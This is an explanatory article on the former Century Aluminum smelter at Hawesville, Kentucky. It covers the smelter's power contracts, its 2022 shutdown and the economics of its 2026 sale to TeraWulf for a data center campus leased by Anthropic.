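# Hawesville, Kentucky: from Century Aluminum smelter to Anthropic data center campus

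## Hawesville, the site and the companies involved

Hawesville is a small city in western Kentucky, on the Ohio River across from Indiana. It had 1,023 residents at the 2020 census. It is the seat of Hancock County, which had 9,095 residents and is part of the Owensboro metropolitan area. From 1969 to 2022, a smelter at Hawesville made aluminum by running a strong electric current through refined ore day and night. Century Aluminum shut the smelter because of high energy prices and sold the site in February 2026 to TeraWulf, a company that builds data centers. A data center is one or more buildings that house computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. TeraWulf is demolishing the smelter and building a campus it calls Justified Data, which the artificial intelligence company Anthropic has leased for 20 years.

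### The town and the site

The smelter employed more than 600 people, about one job for every 15 county residents. Other industrial plants are south of the site, and farmland and scattered houses lie to the north and west, according to the *Raylan Data Center Noise Assessment Summary Report* (2026) by ERM, a consultancy hired by TeraWulf's subsidiary. The homes nearest to any of the three planned buildings are in Indiana, about 3,200 feet to the east across the river. The nearest in Hawesville are two houses about 4,400 feet to the south.

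Published figures for the size of the site differ by a factor of three. The best is the "approximately 750 acres" at 1627 State Route 3543 that Century Aluminum reported selling in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The local newspaper took its figure from the same filing. A July story on the technology news site SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026), gives 790 acres but no basis for the number, so 750 is safer to use.

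The smallest figure, 250 acres, covers only land fit for construction. WKU Public Radio's *Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter* (2026) described a facility with more than 250 "buildable" acres. The television station WDRB later applied the number to the whole campus, tagging its July story, *Kentucky lands $19B AI data campus deal with Anthropic*, with the phrase "250-acre data center campus". It is less clear why only a third of the tract counts as buildable. Some of the construction area lies in the Ohio River floodplain, where TeraWulf needed a state permit to build, and this may explain part of the difference.

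The permit appears in TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* (2026), filed on August 14. The filing includes the power contract and sworn answers to the state's questions. It is the fullest single account of the campus, but TeraWulf's lawyers wrote it to argue for the project.

### The companies, the utilities and the regulator

Century Aluminum is a publicly traded aluminum producer based in Chicago. As part of the price for the Hawesville site, it took a 6.8% stake in Raylan Data Holdings, the TeraWulf affiliate that is to develop and own the data center. Century will have no part in building or running the data center.

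TeraWulf, of Easton, Maryland, began as a bitcoin miner, running warehouses of specialized computers that earn the digital currency by performing calculations. Its move into AI was well under way before the Hawesville lease. In its results for 2025, the company named hosting high-performance computing as its main source of growth and described its mining equipment as a legacy business. Skibell (2026), in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*, treated the lease as the deal that cements the move. TeraWulf has told Hancock County that it will not mine cryptocurrency at Hawesville.

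TeraWulf buys old industrial sites that already have heavy electrical connections. *Our Sites*, the company's web page on its campuses, lists five, but only Lake Mariner, at a former coal plant in Barker, New York, is operating. TeraWulf therefore has some experience with this kind of conversion, but not a long record.

The Justified Data campus in Kentucky appears under several names. Justified DataPower LLC, a TeraWulf subsidiary, bought the land and signed the power contract. The cover of ERM's noise study has the name "Raylan Data Center", after the affiliate in which Century holds its stake. Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* (2026) reported that Fluor, a Texas construction company, has a contract to build the three buildings.

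Anthropic, the tenant, is the California company that makes Claude, a family of AI models. It will pay TeraWulf about $19 billion in rent over 20 years and install its own computers in buildings TeraWulf owns.

Two utilities will supply the electricity. Big Rivers Electric Corporation, in Owensboro, owns power plants and high-voltage lines and sells wholesale power. Kenergy, in Henderson, buys that power and sells it at retail to homes and businesses, including those in Hancock County. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (PSC), the state agency that approves utility rates and special contracts, took up the campus's power contract as Case No. 2026-00115.

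### Outline of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The smelter starts operating. |
| August 2013 | Century signs the power agreement under which the smelter runs until it closes. |
| Summer 2022 | Century announces that it will idle the smelter. |
| February 2, 2026 | Century sells the site to Justified DataPower. |
| February 24, 2026 | TeraWulf holds its first public meeting in the county; about 200 people attend. |
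| March 20, 2026 | Kenergy, Big Rivers and Justified DataPower sign the electric service agreement. |
| July 6, 2026 | TeraWulf announces the lease with Anthropic. |
| July 27, 2026 | The PSC holds a public meeting at Hancock County High School. |
| August 6, 2026 | Governor Andy Beshear orders closer scrutiny of large data centers. |
| August 14, 2026 | TeraWulf files its Energy Plan, with the power contract still before the PSC. |
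| By mid-November 2026 | Fluor has signed the contract for the three buildings. |
| Early December 2026 | The campus is still under development and has no computers in service. |

TeraWulf (2026) announced in July that the first computing capacity was due in the second half of 2027 and the whole campus in early 2028.

### Power, energy and the grid

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. At a site this size it is measured in megawatts (MW), each equal to one million watts or 1,000 kilowatts. Energy is power added up over time, so one megawatt used for an hour is one megawatt-hour (MWh). If the campus drew 482 MW, the most its contract provides for, in every hour of a year, it would use 482 × 8,760 MWh, or about 4.2 million MWh. Skibell compared 400 MW to the load of a medium-size city, meaning the power its customers draw at a given moment. A large customer usually pays for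 each megawatt-hour of energy it uses and also for each kilowatt of its highest demand, because the utility must keep enough equipment ready for that peak.

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) manages the regional grid and runs its wholesale electricity markets, two of which matter here. In the energy market, generators sell the electricity itself. Prices change through the day and from place to place, since crowded lines can make power more expensive at some points than at others. The campus has kept the smelter's name for its pricing point, "BREC.Century", where BREC stands for Big Rivers Electric Corporation.

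Capacity is sold separately from energy. A buyer of capacity pays for a commitment that generation will be available when the grid needs it, whether or not the plant runs. The two prices can move independently. Energy might be cheap in a mild year while capacity becomes expensive because old power plants are closing. The campus plans to buy all its energy and capacity from the market through Big Rivers, so it would be exposed to both prices.

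Transmission lines carry electricity in bulk at high voltage, because delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, so less energy is lost as heat. Distribution lines then carry it the last few miles at lower voltages to nearly all homes and shops. The campus, like the smelter before it, connects directly to the transmission system, through five 161-kilovolt Big Rivers circuits.

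Those circuits are much of the reason TeraWulf wanted the property. A developer starting on open land can wait years for new lines. Nazar Khan, TeraWulf's chief operating officer, argued in Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* that building the same connection today would cost an enormous amount. (A brownfield is a former industrial site.) Khan has an interest in saying so, but in *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans* (Boling, 2026), Mike Baker, who directs economic development for the Hancock County Industrial Foundation, also called the existing power system a big part of the site's appeal.

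Kenergy has the exclusive legal right to sell retail electricity in the territory that includes the site, so it will sell the campus its power even though that power won't pass through Kenergy's distribution lines. Big Rivers will buy the power from MISO's markets and sell it to Kenergy, which will sell it to Justified DataPower.

Both utilities are cooperatives, which means they belong to their customers, or "members". A cooperative collects enough to cover its costs and satisfy its lenders, and credits whatever remains to the members. An investor-owned utility, by contrast, belongs to shareholders who expect a return on their capital, and regulators set its rates at a level that allows one. Kenergy's customers own Kenergy, which owns Big Rivers jointly with other local distribution cooperatives. Under the March contract, Justified DataPower also becomes a member of Kenergy.

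TeraWulf argued in its Energy Plan that the two cooperatives, as non-profits, have "no incentive to subsidize a data center". That seems right, but cooperative ownership is a weakness if a very large customer fails or leaves, because there are no outside shareholders to absorb the loss and the remaining members have to cover it. Big Rivers has already had smelters leave its system, and it still has regulatory assets from that period, which are past costs that the PSC allows it to collect from customers later. TeraWulf estimates that Big Rivers has also gone without about $40 million in transmission revenue since the Hawesville smelter closed.

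### Why the campus is both 401 MW and 482 MW

Accounts of the campus give its size as 401, 480 or 482 MW, all of which are valid. The maximum contract demand, the most power that the utilities must deliver to the site in any month, is 482 MW, which TeraWulf rounds down to 480 MW on its website. Anthropic has leased the critical IT load, the power available to the computers alone, which is 401 MW.

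The remaining 81 MW of the 482 MW contract covers the chillers and fans that cool the computers, lighting and ventilation for the buildings, and the power that transformers lose as they step the voltage down. The contract therefore allows up to about 20% on top of the computers' 401 MW. The average over a year should be lower, because the contract has to cover the hottest afternoons, when cooling equipment works hardest.

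In slides for its February public meeting, TeraWulf gave the smelter's continuous use as 482 MW, so the campus's limit is the old smelter's load carried over. Baker estimated the smelter's use at 450 to 480 MW. TeraWulf has since raised its figure for how much computing will fit within that limit. In June 2026 it told Kentucky's attorney general, who had questioned the utilities and TeraWulf in the PSC case, that the buildings would hold about 370 MW of computing. The lease a month later was for 401 MW. The contract limit stayed at 482 MW, so the allowance for cooling and losses shrank from about 112 MW to 81 MW.

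That margin is tight compared with another TeraWulf project. The company helped develop a campus in Abernathy, Texas, with 168 MW of computing, and Data Center Frontier put the campus's total utility requirement at about 240 MW, a ratio of 1.43. The comparison is rough because the Texas total may include spare capacity, and the two sites have different weather and perhaps different cooling equipment.

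TeraWulf nevertheless advertises "additional scalable capacity beyond 401 MW" at Hawesville. The present connection may have room for it, depending on how much power the cooling needs. If cooling and losses added 10% at the peak, 482 MW could support about 438 MW of computers, or about 419 MW if they added 15%. At the full 20%, there would be almost no spare capacity, and any expansion would need a higher limit in the power contract.

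## The aluminum smelter and its power supply, 1969 to 2022

The smelter needed up to 482 MW around the clock because of the way it made aluminum.

### How the smelter made aluminum

Aluminum ore holds the metal in a tight bond with oxygen, which heat alone can't practically break. A refinery first turns the ore into alumina, a white powder of aluminum oxide. The smelter dissolves the alumina in molten fluoride salt at about 960°C, in a lined steel tank called a pot, and passes direct current through it. Liquid aluminum collects at the bottom. The oxygen combines with carbon blocks (anodes) that hang in the bath, slowly consuming them:

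2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

This process is called electrolysis. Each aluminum atom needs three electrons, so a tonne of metal takes just under 3 million ampere-hours, however good the equipment. Multiplying that by the voltage across the pot gives the energy used. At a typical 4.5 volts, a tonne takes about 13.4 MWh. Much of this energy becomes the heat that keeps the bath molten.

Hawesville used more electricity per tonne of aluminum. In *Joint Application of Kenergy Corp. and Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2013), the Kentucky Public Service Commission put the smelter's demand at 482 MW with a 98% load factor, meaning that average use was 98% of the peak. Annual use was therefore 482 × 0.98 × 8,760, or about 4.14 million MWh. Dividing by the plant's capacity of 250,000 tonnes gives about 16.5 MWh per tonne, more than a typical American home uses in a year. This figure covers the whole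 plant, including the ovens that baked the anodes and the losses in converting alternating current to direct current.

A smelter connects its pots in a long series, called a potline, so that the same current flows through all of them. If the current stops for more than a few hours, the baths start to freeze, and restarting the line can take months. The U.S. Geological Survey reported that a power failure in February 2022 shut down a potline with a capacity of 110,000 tonnes a year at the Albras smelter in Brazil. Hawesville had five potlines, each with a capacity of about 50,000 tonnes a year.

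### Owners, products and output

National Steel and Southwire, a Georgia wire and cable maker, developed the plant, which operated as National Southwire Aluminum. Smelting began in 1969, according to EPA's 1994 summary of pollution at the site, *NPL Site Narrative for National Southwire Aluminum Co*. Wood Mackenzie's *Hawesville aluminium smelter* and Century both date the plant to 1970, perhaps because the potlines started up in stages.

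Southwire sold the smelter, which had 800 employees, to Century for $450 million in 2001, according to GlobeSt's *California Firm Buys Kentucky Aluminum Plant* (2001). Century took 80% at first and the other 20% in 2003. Southwire kept a nearby rod and cable mill and remained one of Century's main customers. Century's largest customer was Glencore, a Swiss commodities company that also owned 42.9% of its shares in early 2022.

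Four of the five potlines could make high-purity aluminum, which sells for more than the standard grade. Century Aluminum's *Form 10-K* for 2021 lists defense and aerospace as major uses and calls Hawesville the largest producer of this metal in North America. Century's press releases tend to call the metal "military-grade", though it also has civilian uses. The plant also made standard aluminum and could deliver it molten to nearby customers.

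In its last years the smelter rarely ran at full capacity. Century idled one potline in March 2009, during the recession, and planned to restart it by early 2011. When aluminum prices fell in late 2015, the company shut about 60% of the plant. It began restarting that capacity in 2018, had equipment failures in December 2020, and produced 172,000 tonnes in 2021. By early 2022 the smelter was back to about 80% of capacity. TeraWulf's figure of 482 MW for the smelter's continuous power use therefore fits 2013 much better than the years after 2015.

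### From Big Rivers' power plants to the market

From about 1970 to 1998, Big Rivers supplied all of the smelter's power through Kenergy and its predecessor, Green River Electric. That arrangement ended when Big Rivers emerged from bankruptcy. Under its 1998 reorganization plan, Big Rivers leased its power plants for 25 years to an affiliate of Louisville Gas & Electric, a large Kentucky utility. Another of the utility's affiliates then supplied about 70% of the smelter's power at fixed prices, and Kenergy bought the rest on the wholesale market.

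The fixed-price supply was due to end in 2010, and Century expected market power to be cheaper by then. But by late 2007 market power cost $50 to $60 per MWh, while the fixed-price power cost about $25. Century then supported a deal, completed in July 2009, that returned the power plants to Big Rivers and committed the cooperative to supply most of the smelter's power through 2023.

Century could leave that contract on 12 months' notice if it decided to stop smelting, and it gave notice on August 20, 2012. The smelter's power bill was then $206 million a year, or about $50 per MWh, and made up almost 40% of the cost of producing its metal. Market prices for power had fallen, and Kentucky Industrial Utility Customers, a group of other large power users, estimated that buying at those prices would save Century about $61 million a year.

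Century kept smelting under new contracts it negotiated with Big Rivers and Kenergy, which took effect on August 20, 2013, the day after the old ones ended. Big Rivers bought energy and capacity from MISO and sold them to Kenergy, which resold them to Century. None of the power had to come from Big Rivers' own plants. Century later handled the market purchases through an affiliate, according to *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026), Big Rivers' filing for the campus's power contract.

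Kentucky's attorney general argued that the 2013 arrangement broke state law by letting one retail customer shop for power. The PSC disagreed because Kenergy was still the retail seller and nothing in the law required it to buy from Big Rivers.

The transmission lines were a harder problem. Big Rivers wanted to idle Coleman Station, a 443 MW coal plant next to the smelter, because it no longer had a customer for the power. MISO found that without Coleman, the transmission system could reliably supply only 338 MW to the smelter, and any load above that would be subject to interruption when a line was out of service. Century agreed to pay to keep Coleman available until May 30, 2014, while it installed equipment to help the smelter withstand short interruptions. Big Rivers has since demolished Coleman and now describes the full 482 MW as available to the site. MISO's finding is 13 years old,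 so it doesn't show how much the lines could carry today with one out of service.

### What the smelters' departure cost other customers

Hawesville accounted for a little over a third of Big Rivers' load and about 40% of its revenue, a PSC spokesman told WKMS (2013), a public radio station. Century's other Kentucky smelter, at Sebree, moved to market power on January 31, 2014. Losing the two smelters cut Big Rivers' member load by 850 MW, or more than half.

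The industrial customers' group wanted the PSC to keep the option of charging Century for part of the cost of the power plants that Big Rivers had built to serve it, but only if the smelter became profitable. Century replied that its 2009 contracts had no exit fee, that it expected only to break even at market prices, and that it needed any later profits to make up for years of underinvestment. The PSC sided with Century, whose smelter had almost 700 jobs.

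The decision makes sense if Century would otherwise have closed the plant, because the other customers would then have lost its power payments anyway, along with the $7.7 million a year it was expected to pay for transmission. It is less clear why a charge on future profits would have forced a closure, and refusing that charge left the other customers with nearly all of the risk.

Rating agencies cut Big Rivers' credit below investment grade in 2013, which made borrowing more expensive. The Journal Enterprise (2014), a local newspaper, reported that one of the rate increases the cooperative requested, for $70.4 million a year, took effect in February 2014, but customers saw no immediate change because Big Rivers offset it with reserve funds.

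Other costs went into regulatory assets. A utility normally recovers the cost of a power plant through depreciation, an amount it includes in rates each year. For plants that had lost their load, the PSC had Big Rivers postpone this charge and keep a running total. Big Rivers later asked to add the remaining value of coal units it was retiring. These balances together became the "Smelter Loss Mitigation" regulatory assets. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2020) lists them as of the end of 2019:

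| Item | Approximate balance |
|---|---|
| Wilson Station, postponed depreciation | $120.5 million |
| Coleman Station, remaining value | $117.1 million |
| Station Two, retirement costs | $90.4 million |
| Coleman Station, postponed depreciation | $37.2 million |
| Reid Station Unit 1, remaining value | $6.0 million |
| Management audit | $0.7 million |
| **Total** | **$371.9 million** |

The $372 million did not include the cost of dismantling Coleman and Reid. Losing the smelters as customers probably doesn't account for the whole amount. Reid, for example, needed environmental controls that Big Rivers considered uneconomic, and some of these old coal units might have closed even if the smelters had remained customers.

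Big Rivers proposed to write off about $91 million of the balance in 2021. The Kentucky Public Service Commission confirmed the following March that the cooperative could not recover the one-time write-off from its members through rates. The members still bore the loss indirectly, because it reduced the equity of the cooperative they own.

The balance was $181.4 million at the end of 2025, down from $187.9 million a year earlier, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for Annual Review* (2026). It appears to include $81.5 million for Green Station, another power plant, which was added in 2021. If so, only about $100 million remains from the original items. The full balance averages about $1,500 for each of roughly 118,000 retail customers, although large industrial customers would pay far more than households. Big Rivers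 expects to clear the balance in about ten years, and part of the campus's payments could go toward it.

### The shutdown in 2022

For several years, buying power from the market worked well for Century. It paid the day-ahead price, set one day before delivery, at the Indiana Hub pricing point. Wittbecker (2022), in *CRU Aluminum*, a column on the metals trade, gave average prices of $41.68 per MWh for 2018, $38.85 for 2019, $29.37 for 2020 and $58.08 for 2021. In June 2022 the price went above $200.

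On June 22, 2022, Century Aluminum announced it would temporarily idle the whole smelter. It expected the shutdown to last nine to twelve months, until energy prices returned to more normal levels. Jesse Gary, the chief executive, blamed the war in Ukraine for a global rise in energy prices and said the cost of power for Hawesville had more than tripled from its historical average. Idling began on June 27. The Owensboro Times reported that a letter to staff scheduled 628 layoffs between August 5 and 12. Johnny Roberts, the head of the county government, said Century had given him no assurance that the plant would reopen, the Associated Press reported in *Kentucky aluminum plant cuts off production, lays off 600 workers* (2022).

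The price of aluminum was also falling. It reached about $4,000 per tonne on the London Metal Exchange in early March and closed at $2,479.50 on the day of the announcement, according to Fastmarkets' *Century’s Hawesville smelter to close as energy soars, Aluminium prices slump*. American buyers also paid a regional premium of about 33 cents per pound, or $728 per tonne, so standard metal sold for roughly $3,200 per tonne.

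At 16.5 MWh per tonne, every increase of $10 per MWh adds $165 to the cost of a tonne of aluminum. The table compares the cost of power at several prices with that selling price of $3,200:

| Price of power, per MWh | Cost of power per tonne of aluminum | Share of the June 2022 selling price |
|---|---|---|
| $42 (average for 2018 to 2021) | $693 | 22% |
| $58 (average for 2021) | $957 | 30% |
| $126 (three times $42) | $2,079 | 65% |
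| $200 (June 2022, Wittbecker's figure) | $3,300 | 103% |

At $200, the electricity alone would have cost more than standard metal sold for. Gary's "more than tripled" suggests that Century's average cost was lower, so $200 may have been a short peak. Even at $126, only about $1,100 per tonne would have been left for alumina, carbon, wages and everything else. The high-purity metal sold for more, which would have helped somewhat.

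Century did not immediately reply when Fastmarkets asked whether falling aluminum prices had also contributed to the decision. The drop of about $1,500 a tonne since March must have made it harder to keep the smelter running, since at March prices it might have covered its other costs even with very expensive power. Still, rising power prices better explain the timing. Alcoa, another American producer, cut output at its smelter in Warrick, Indiana, within about a week, and European smelters had been closing capacity because of energy prices since late 2021, according to S&P Global (2022).

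Wittbecker blamed power suppliers for refusing to offer Century competitive long-term prices. That explanation leaves out the contract Century gave up in 2013, which would have run through 2023. At the contract's 2013 price of about $50 per MWh, power would have cost about $825 per tonne of metal. Big Rivers' rates could have risen since, and Century said in 2013 that it couldn't survive on them. But by leaving the contract, Century traded a steadier price for a lower one that could rise sharply.

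Wittbecker estimated that restarting the smelter would cost about $40 million. Century Aluminum wrote down the plant's value by $159.4 million for the quarter that ended on June 30. Such a large write-down so soon after the announcement suggests that the company was already less sure of a restart than its press release implied.

### What remained at the site

The five 161-kilovolt circuits run from the Coleman switchyard, where Big Rivers' lines meet, to the old smelter substation. Big Rivers explained in its *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026) that it will disconnect the circuits from that substation and attach them to a new one that TeraWulf is to build. The cooperative will also replace aging equipment in the switchyard, including nine circuit breakers and eighteen disconnect switches. TeraWulf must pay for both jobs in advance, at an estimated total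 of $11.3 million. Much of the equipment at either end needs replacing, so the valuable part of the old connection is the lines and their capacity.

Big Rivers kept the lines in service after the smelter closed but lost the revenue from them. TeraWulf's estimate of $40 million in lost revenue equals about $10 million a year over four years. The campus would pay close to that amount annually, so TeraWulf may have applied today's charge to the whole period. A smelter running at 80% of capacity might have paid less.

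The smelter also polluted groundwater. Its operators had put used pot linings, which contain cyanide, into a clay-lined pond, and in 1979 the company found the pond was leaking. In 1985 it found cyanide in one of three wells that supplied drinking water to more than 1,000 employees, and the wells went out of service. The EPA detected cyanide, arsenic, lead and nickel in groundwater and ditch sediment in 1989, and in 1994 it added the site to its national list of priority hazardous waste cleanups.

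## From idled smelter to sale, June 2022 to February 2026

Century idled the smelter in June 2022 because of energy prices. It expected to restart within a year but never did. From late 2024 it considered whether to restart the smelter or sell the site. It sold the site in February 2026, when American buyers were paying about two-thirds more for aluminum than when the smelter shut down.

### Why the smelter stayed shut

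In May 2023, with the planned nine-to-twelve-month shutdown nearly over, S&P Global (2023) reported that a restart was still "wait and see". By February 2024, power was cheap again. Century Aluminum (2024) told analysts that month that Midwest power for the rest of the year was trading in the high $20s to low $30s per MWh. At $30, the power for a tonne of Hawesville aluminum would have cost about $495, well below the $693 average for 2018 to 2021, when the smelter was running. The high power prices that Century had given as its reason for the shutdown had therefore mostly gone within two years.

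The price of alumina was one remaining obstacle to a restart. When an analyst asked in November 2024 why Century wasn't restarting idle capacity, Gary replied that its working smelters had alumina under contract, but Century would have to buy alumina for any new production at market prices. Century Aluminum (2024) put that price at a record $715 per tonne. A tonne of aluminum takes about 1.9 tonnes of alumina, so the alumina would have cost about $1,350, nearly three times as much as the power.

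On the same call, Gary said outside parties had asked about redeveloping Hawesville, possibly as an AI data center. Century had hired financial advisers and begun a formal review, though Gary still saw value in restarting the smelter if aluminum prices rose.

U.S. aluminum prices rose, largely because of tariffs. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. President Trump raised the aluminum tariff from 10% to 25% in March 2025, ended all exemptions, and doubled the rate to 50% in June. American smelters benefit because the country imports so much aluminum that the tariff raises the price of domestic metal too. The increase appears in the regional premium, called the Midwest premium.

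Gary said in Century Aluminum's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that the tariff strengthened the case for restarting Hawesville, but that Mt. Holly, Century's South Carolina smelter, would come first. By August he was negotiating final terms for Hawesville and expected to finish the review by the end of September, according to Century's *CENX Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The Aluminium International Today headline *Century Aluminum making progress in Hawesville smelter restart* was misleading because Gary had been answering a question about a deal with a developer.

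The review then ran past its deadline. Gary explained in Century Aluminum's *3rd Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that new bidders had appeared and needed time to study the site. He also said rising metal prices "continue to bolster restart economics" at Hawesville. Prices had risen further by February 2026, when he discussed the completed sale in Century Aluminum's *CENX Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026).

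| Date | Tariff | London price, per tonne | Midwest premium, per tonne | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 10%, with exemptions | $2,480 | $728 | $3,210 |
| February 2025 | 10%, rise to 25% announced | $2,700 | $860 | $3,560 |
| August 2025 | 50% | $2,600 | $1,600 | $4,200 |
| November 2025 | 50% | $2,850 | $1,950 | $4,800 |
| February 2026 | 50% | $3,100 | $2,290 | $5,390 |

### What a restart would have cost and earned

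Tariffs had helped restart Hawesville once before. In 2018 Century thanked President Trump for earlier tariffs when it announced that it was restarting idle potlines there (Kentucky Cabinet for Economic Development, 2018). That restart went slowly. Argus, a commodity news service, reported that poor-quality alumina disrupted the pots when two of the three potlines had not yet started.

Gary gave no cost for another restart. An analyst recalled a figure of $45 million to $50 million per potline from 2018, but Gary said that wasn't exactly right and that much had changed since. Argus reported that Century had once expected to spend only $13 million on one Hawesville line because some of its pots needed no work.

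Mt. Holly is probably a better guide to the cost of restarting Hawesville than Wittbecker's $40 million estimate, which dates from 2022, before the plant had been idle for three years. Century Aluminum (2025) announced in August that it would spend about $50 million at Mt. Holly to restart just over 50,000 tonnes of annual capacity, the equivalent of one Hawesville potline. It also needed about $15 million for raw materials. At $65 million per potline, restarting all five at Hawesville would have cost about $325 million.

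Century expected the extra metal from Mt. Holly to earn about $25 million a quarter before interest, tax and depreciation, at November 2025 prices. At the same margin, about $2,000 per tonne, Hawesville's full 250,000 tonnes would have earned $500 million a year. Hawesville would surely have earned less, because it had rarely run at full capacity since 2015 and would have had to rehire a workforce of about 600, while Mt. Holly was already running at 75% of capacity and needed only about 100 more workers. But even half the margin would have repaid the $325 million in a little over a year.

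The main risk was that the profit depended on the tariff. Century's realized Midwest premium was $436 per tonne in the last quarter of 2024. If it had fallen from $1,950 back to that level, about three-quarters of the $2,000 margin would have disappeared. Gary expected the tariffs to last and noted that they had survived a court challenge, but a later president could still lower them.

County officials had been asking for a restart throughout. Johnny Roberts told Boling that around April 2025 the county had offered to help Century pursue federal funding. Century replied that business conditions did not justify reopening. That is hard to reconcile with what Gary was telling investors, unless Century meant that a restart looked worse than a sale.

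Mike Baker of the county's industrial foundation gave WKU Public Radio a slightly different account. He said talks about a restart had taken place as recently as a few months before the sale, and that discussions turned to other uses when those talks failed. Century had been formally considering other uses since November 2024, so Baker may have been describing how it looked from Hancock County. He had also hoped for another manufacturer. He told News From The States that in 2022 he didn't think anybody "even knew what a data center was".

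### The new smelter in Oklahoma

While Hawesville was idle, Century was planning a new smelter, and Kentucky was the early favorite. In March 2024 the U.S. Department of Energy selected the project for a grant of up to $500 million. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group, gave the planned location as the Mississippi River Basin, "with a preference for Kentucky". Governor Beshear hoped to bring the plant to the eastern part of the state and said it could be one of the two largest projects ever built there, according to the Kentucky Cabinet for Economic Development (2024). The northeastern area under consideration is across the state from Hawesville, so a plant there would not have restored Hancock County's smelter jobs.

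Century and the U.S. Department of Energy finalized the grant in January 2025, though the new smelter still had no site. That April, the department's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Determination* (2025) listed the state as "TBD". On January 26, 2026, a week before it sold Hawesville, Century announced that it would build the new smelter in Inola, Oklahoma, near Tulsa, with Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA), a large producer from the United Arab Emirates. EGA is to own 60% and Century 40%.

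Electricity is the usual explanation for Kentucky's loss. Beshear had tried to arrange clean power for the plant, but coal and gas generated 93% of the state's electricity in 2024, Gallucci reported in *Loss of green smelter highlights Kentucky’s need for clean electricity*. Matt Aboud, a Century executive, did not mention Kentucky but said Oklahoma was well located "from a total energy perspective" and that a smelter needs a strategy covering all kinds of fuel.

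EGA may have mattered as much. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awardee to Build First American Aluminum Smelter Since 1980* (2026) traces EGA's investment in Oklahoma to a May 2025 agreement between the two governments. If EGA was already committed to Oklahoma, joining it there would have given Century a partner with money and its own smelting technology.

The Oklahoma smelter was still a plan when Century sold Hawesville. The partners had not signed a power contract with the local utility, PSO, and Century expected the final investment decision in the fourth quarter of 2026. Century Aluminum (2026) reported in August that it had completed the Mt. Holly expansion.

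### The terms of the sale

Century Aluminum and Justified DataPower signed and completed the sale on February 2, 2026. Century reported in its securities filing that the price was $200 million in cash plus the 6.8% stake in Raylan Data Holdings. The cash works out to about $267,000 per acre, or $415,000 per megawatt of the old smelter's 482 MW.

The stake is "non-dilutive", which means Century keeps its full 6.8% however much money others put into the project, and Century doesn't have to contribute to construction. Starting one year after the data center begins operating, Century can require Raylan to buy the stake. If the first computers start on schedule in the second half of 2027, Century could sell as early as the second half of 2028. The filing's summary of the agreement doesn't include the method for setting the price.

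Peter Trpkovski, Century's chief financial officer, told analysts that the stake was worth "well in excess" of the $200 million in cash. For that to be true, the data center would have to be worth more than about $2.9 billion after its debts. The campus had no tenant yet, so he based his estimate on typical rents, TeraWulf's operating margins and the market values of similar companies. If he was right, the whole deal was worth more than $400 million to Century.

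Buyer and seller also agreed to compensate each other for certain liabilities, which left Century with some risk of later claims. Construction & Demolition Recycling, a trade publication, noted that terms on environmental liability, permits and demolition appear throughout the 39-page document. Separately, Century wrote down $9.9 million of inventory at Hawesville in its results for the last quarter of 2025 (Century Aluminum, 2026).

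The county had no part in the deal. Roberts said officials learned the buyer's identity only shortly before the sale closed. The land was already zoned for heavy industry, so TeraWulf did not need the county to rezone it.

Besides the buildable land and the grid connection, the property came with a live substation, according to Zacks, an investment research company, but Big Rivers will move the circuits to a new substation, which makes the existing one less useful. Kerri Langlais, TeraWulf's chief strategy officer, told Boling that the campus would reuse existing infrastructure and would not be "a new or incremental load on the local grid". Her claim is fair if the campus is compared with the smelter at its peak, but the site had used almost no power since 2022.

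### Why the connection was worth more to a data center

The price of aluminum depends mainly on world markets and tariffs, so a smelter in Kentucky can't charge more when its power becomes more expensive than its competitors'. It therefore needs cheap power for decades. A data center can tolerate expensive power better because its computers and buildings cost much more than its power.

If the computers for the Hawesville campus cost $10 billion and last five years, they average $2 billion a year. Anthropic's rent, agreed five months after the sale, adds about $950 million a year. If the price of power tripled from $42 to $126 per MWh, as it roughly did for the smelter in 2022, the campus would pay at most about $350 million more a year, or about 12% of the combined cost of computers and rent. For the smelter, the same increase came to about $1,390 per tonne of aluminum, or 43% of the price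 of standard aluminum in June 2022.

The connection also saves time. Gary said the site's 482 MW of "immediately available" power had attracted large technology companies. TeraWulf paid $200 million in cash, which equals about eleven weeks of Anthropic's rent. TeraWulf has to spend billions of dollars on construction before it collects any rent, but if the site lets it open even one year sooner than it could elsewhere, the purchase price is small compared with that year's rent.

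A smelter could have used the grid connection just as quickly. Century estimated that Mt. Holly would take about nine months to restart, while TeraWulf expected to need at least a year and a half to bring its first computers online. The connection therefore saved time mainly compared with other data center sites, many of which would need new lines. Because sites with existing connections were scarce, Century could ask for more than the land and old equipment would otherwise have been worth.

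### Lost aluminum capacity or productive reuse

The case against the sale is that the United States gave up a smelter it could have restarted, just as the government was using tariffs to increase production. Metalnomist's *Century Hawesville Aluminum Smelter Sale Signals a Shift From Metal to Data* argued that the country had lost the option to restore 250,000 tonnes a year. Bell (2026), in *Century's Hawesville smelter sale in the context of US primary aluminum*, also discussed the sale alongside stronger trade protection and the continuing problem of electricity costs.

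The Department of Energy counted four operating U.S. smelters in February 2026, down from 33. The four produced 683,500 tonnes a year, while the 33 had once produced as much as 5 million. Hawesville at full capacity would have increased the 2026 output by 37%.

Century Aluminum responded in *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* (2026) that the site would return to "productive use" while the company invested in Mt. Holly and Oklahoma. The planned Oklahoma smelter would have a capacity of 750,000 tonnes a year, three times that of Hawesville, and Century's 40% share alone would be 300,000 tonnes. A new plant should also need less electricity per tonne than Hawesville, where the potlines were more than 50 years old.

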